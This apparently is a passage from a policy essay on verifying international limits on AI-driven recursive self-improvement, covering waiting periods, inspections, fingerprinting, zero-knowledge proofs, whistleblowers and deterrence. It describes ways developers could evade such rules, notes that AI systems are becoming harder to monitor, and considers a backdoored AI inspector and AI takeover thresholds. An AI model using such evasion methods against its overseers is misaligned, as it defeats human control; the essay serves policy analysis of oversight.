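A harder problem is that the rate of progress is difficult to measure even when everyone cooperates. If a treaty had limited progress to twice the old pace, some reasonable estimates of Anthropic's recent progress would have put the company over the limit and others under it. Faster progress can also come from more compute or better data, and it shows up only after the research that caused it.

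*The time between model generations* is easy to measure if everybody agrees on what a generation is. But developers now update models often and in small steps, so a developer could stretch the official gap to a year while improving the same model every week. Ten improvements of 10% each multiply performance by 2.6. Release dates are public, but the dates that matter are when a company starts using each model internally, and only the company knows those.

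In the longer term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly rather than any of these things. Independent assessors would estimate the danger of each company's operations, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold, for example a 1% chance of an AI takeover per month. This would reward real precautions instead of good scores. But the group admits that such estimates are subjective and that governments could abuse them. American and Chinese assessors also seem unlikely to agree on a number when METR and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

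Researchers are doubtful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which work should stop. Measures of automation are still worth collecting together, because a developer that lies about one has to keep its compute records, staffing and test scores consistent with the lie.

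### How would anyone check a 60-to-90-day wait?

Amodei's proposed speed limit is probably the easiest limit on RSI to check, because it restricts only which models may do the research and when, so no one has to measure automation. Parekh describes it as a wait before developers can use a "significantly more capable" model to improve the next one. Anthropic's version is a 14-day wait after the training of each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

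Both versions depend on knowing when training ends, which can be unclear. A model usually goes through a long first stage called pretraining and then rounds of reinforcement learning, and developers save usable copies along the way.

| The clock starts when | What an inspector could check | How a developer could weaken the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | The largest training run has stopped | Improve the model further during the wait |
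| All training ends | The weights have stopped changing | Use unfinished copies for research while training continues |
| The model passes a capability test | The evaluator's record of the test | Postpone the test and use the model in the meantime |
| Evaluators receive a fingerprint of the final weights | The fingerprint and its date | Retrain the model slightly and call it a different one |

A fingerprint gives the clearest date, but for it to work, the rule would also have to bar the use of unfinished copies in research and restart the wait after any further training. The rule should define "significantly more capable" relative to the last model that completed a wait. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, a series of small steps might never trigger a wait.

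The inspector would then need a record of every model running inside the company and every job each one did. Because a 60-day wait can begin and end between two quarterly inspections, either an inspector has to be there all the time or the company has to keep logs it can't alter afterwards.

The inspector would also have to judge what each job was for. Anthropic's version exempts safety and security work, so an engineer could label an experiment as a safety test and use it to learn how to build a stronger model. An agent's written reasoning might reveal the real purpose, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A rule with no exemptions would be simpler to check, but safety work would go without the new model's help for two or three months.

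An inspector with every log would still miss some breaches. A researcher might ask the new model a question during a permitted test and remember the answer. If the company releases the model to the public during the wait, a contractor could use it for research like any other customer. A rival developer could do the same, unless the rule covers every company's new models and not only its own.

How much these gaps matter depends on how far the wait would slow progress if everyone obeyed it. A 90-day wait would stretch a six-month development cycle to nine months only if research stopped during the wait, and it wouldn't. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The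 delays weren't longer because researchers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly worse than the one being held back.

Häggström can hardly find words for how inadequate he thinks the 14-day version is. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of RSI from extremely dangerous capabilities, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

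A similar but stricter rule from the AI Futures Project would let developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a sixth as long as the newest model can, compared with about two thirds for a 60-day-old model. An inspector would need much the same evidence for either rule, so the longer wait would restrict developers more without making inspections much more intrusive. But developers would also be more tempted to cheat.

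### Whose inspectors, and under whose law?

METR worked inside Anthropic with the company's consent, and both are in the United States. A Chinese inspector in San Francisco, or an American one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, would be in a very different position.

Trade secrets are the most obvious difficulty. Inspectors who read research logs learn much more than those who count chips, including which ideas worked and, almost as useful, which ones failed. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft agreement. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States and China would demand more access than a domestic regulator would to confirm the same facts. Civil society groups want evaluators to be free to publish what they find, which is reassuring when the evaluator is domestic but would alarm a government if the evaluator were foreign.

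How much a country loses by letting inspectors in depends partly on what spies can already steal. IFP thinks well-resourced states can steal the weights of American models. If so, inspectors might add little to the loss, though that argument would be hard to make to the Senate.

Governments also have good historical reasons to suspect inspectors of spying. In the 1990s the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its banned weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, while it was hiding weapons programmes. The UN replaced the inspection body before the end of the year.

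Military AI research is even harder to verify. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a surprise inspection can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off its computers, and inspectors can still take samples to look for banned chemicals. In an AI laboratory the evidence is on the computers, so a right to log them off would defeat the inspection. But without a similar protection, neither country would let foreign inspectors near a classified data centre, and if the agreement exempted classified data centres, a developer could move its research into one.

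Existing laws also make verification harder. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that helped a Chinese inspector might need a licence. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Governments can solve this by treaty, as they did for chemical weapons inspectors, who have immunities similar to diplomats', though each country would have to change its own law first.

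Verification would often involve more than two countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. An inspector checking whether AI agents had done the research would need the cloud company's records, Moonshot's logs from China, and Thai permission to enter the building.

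Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to admit each other's embedded evaluators in the next year or two. They might accept a weaker arrangement in which each country's evaluators work inside its own companies and the other country checks their records with equipment that both trust. Inspectors from a third country are another option, but even that would take time. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than Washington would have choosing them alone.

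The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines the United States and China opening their AI research to each other, an idea that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed in an interview with Lawfare. If developers had to publish all their research, inspectors would have no secrets to steal, and developers would gain little by racing to make discoveries that their rivals would read about. But publication would also help every developer outside the agreement, and it wouldn't reveal research that a laboratory hides.

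### Proving compliance without showing the model

Most technical work on this problem tries to let an inspector learn that a rule has held and nothing else. A waiting period or an age limit suits this approach fairly well. It could work like this:

1. The developer registers a cryptographic fingerprint of each finished model, without handing over the model.
2. Recording devices that both sides trust note the fingerprint of every model that the developer's research computers load.
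3. A program compares these records with the register and reports only whether any model was too new.
4. A sealed facility repeats a random sample of jobs to confirm that the outputs came from the registered models.

The register has to list permitted models, so that any fingerprint not on it counts as a breach. If it listed forbidden models, a developer could evade it by changing a single weight, which would produce a completely different fingerprint.

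This scheme would cover only the computers that the developer declares as research computers. A new model could legally run on the computers that serve customers, so inspectors would have to confirm that the customers were real. It would also provide no evidence about undeclared data centres. The scheme narrows the problem to finding hidden chips and fake customers, which is progress but leaves a lot to do.

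The AI Futures Project thinks that security features already in chips and software could be enough within one country, because a company probably wouldn't tamper physically with its own data centres. A government might tamper with its own. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted secret keys from processors by tapping their memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An owner with those keys could make a computer falsely certify that it was running approved software. A state that controls its own data centres would have far better tools.

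*Zero-knowledge proofs* let someone prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules, without revealing the data or relying on trusted hardware. But they are slow. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which a chip can run in well under a second. That is practical for a few spot checks, but not for checking the work of millions of agents.

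Another idea is for both sides to agree on an AI inspector that would read the developer's secret records, report whether there was a breach, and then have its memory wiped. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 answers would reveal at most 125 bytes, less than a short paragraph. The inspector could help establish what a job was for, which can't be determined from fingerprints. But each side would worry that the other had built a back door into the inspector or had written records designed to fool it.

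IFP judges that no AI verification technology is mature, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on it. Equipment is also a bottleneck, because researchers need hardware they can break, and a rack of the latest chips can cost more than $3 million. IFP proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. This would show how well verification methods hold up against people with a reason to defeat them.

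Experience from nuclear disarmament suggests that good engineering may not be enough to make verification happen. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium while showing inspectors only a red or green light. The engineers made considerable progress, but the project ended in 2002 without either country putting any weapons material under inspection.

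### Insiders and spies

People who work on a secret project could report it, and they understand what they see better than a satellite analyst does. California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger, and IFP thinks the law could apply to automated research. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further.

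But a laboratory where agents do nearly all the research might need only a handful of people, and a small staff is much less likely to give a secret away than a large one. Whistleblowing is therefore likely to work better before full RSI than after it has begun, so whistleblower protections are worth setting up early.

Reporting one's own government to foreigners is also far more dangerous than reporting a company to a regulator. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An agreement could include protections for such people, but the government they had exposed would have to honour them. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews. When the war began four months later, the inspectors had interviewed no one outside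 Iraq.

National intelligence services can look for evidence of automated AI research without anyone's permission. IFP wants American agencies to concentrate on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and the laboratories' computer systems, partly because a deal might be reached before the technology to verify it is ready. Unlike satellite images, intercepted messages could show that a company's managers had told staff to ignore a waiting period.

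But intelligence is hard to use in a dispute. A government that publishes an intercepted message may lose the source, and if it doesn't publish, other countries have to take its word. Most members of a wider agreement would have no comparable intelligence agencies and would depend on what the United States or China chose to tell them. That is a good reason for an agreement to have its own inspectors, even if they see less than those agencies do.

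The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some spying in their 1972 arms agreements. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, and not to deliberately hide things from them. An AI agreement could protect satellites in the same way. But it could hardly require developers to let hackers in, because a hacker with enough access to check for automated research could also steal the model.

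### Should verification come before a deal?

Scientific American reported in June that Anthropic believes a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories could show that they had slowed. IFP similarly argues, citing nuclear arms control, that states often won't sign an agreement until they can verify compliance. It says a deal made today would need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres, and warns that without better verification tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

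A rule that nobody can check puts the honest party at a disadvantage, as the nuclear test moratorium did when the Soviet Union prepared its tests in secret. Partial checks can also shift competition to whatever is left unchecked. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Both then put several warheads on each missile, adding thousands to their arsenals over the next decade. A treaty that counted only training runs could similarly lead developers to put their effort into automated research.

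Others would start with what governments can already check. The AI Futures Project believes the United States could today make its own companies slow down with almost no preparation, using auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties. It wants trials now, partly so that officials learn to run such a system before they need it. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect want governments to start negotiating immediately on international thresholds and an authority that can verify compliance.

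A deterrence calculation gives this side some support. In Gould and Bostock's model, ignoring a 60-day wait would save a developer about 126 days. At METR's doubling time, the length of task its models could handle would grow 2.2-fold in that period, a gain of 1.2 times the starting level. If the penalty for getting caught is equivalent to losing 5 times the starting level, a detection chance of about 20% is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. Auditors, insiders and intelligence services could plausibly achieve that between them. But the required chance is low because the limit is so weak. Cheats would gain far more by breaking a rule strict enough to prevent RSI, so imperfect checks would be less likely to deter them.

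Governments can make up for weak verification by choosing a broader rule that is easier to check. The AI Futures Project's simplest option requires companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so auditors have no research to classify. The project thinks that countries that don't trust each other might have to temporarily switch off most of their AI chips if they made an agreement without preparation. Inspectors could easily confirm this, but it would be extremely expensive. Better verification tools would mainly make restraint less expensive, by letting inspectors distinguish dangerous work from the rest.

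Almost everyone in this debate wants verification tools, so the two sides are closer than they appear. IFP proposes that the United States use its new dialogue with China to discuss which verification methods each country would accept and to write common guidelines for automated research. Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest limits, would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures. The two sides disagree about whether to restrain anything in the meantime. IFP says that automated research doesn't yet justify limits, while the civil society groups want to limit RSI until developers can do it safely.

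An agreement to build tools costs little and reveals few secrets, which makes it realistic for 2027. Governments could also use it as an excuse to postpone everything else while research becomes more automated. In 1959 the United States began Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere and in space. It launched the first Vela satellites a week after the treaty took effect. If full RSI is a year or two away, a programme that starts now won't have four years, so governments would have to negotiate the limits while engineers are still building the tools to check them.
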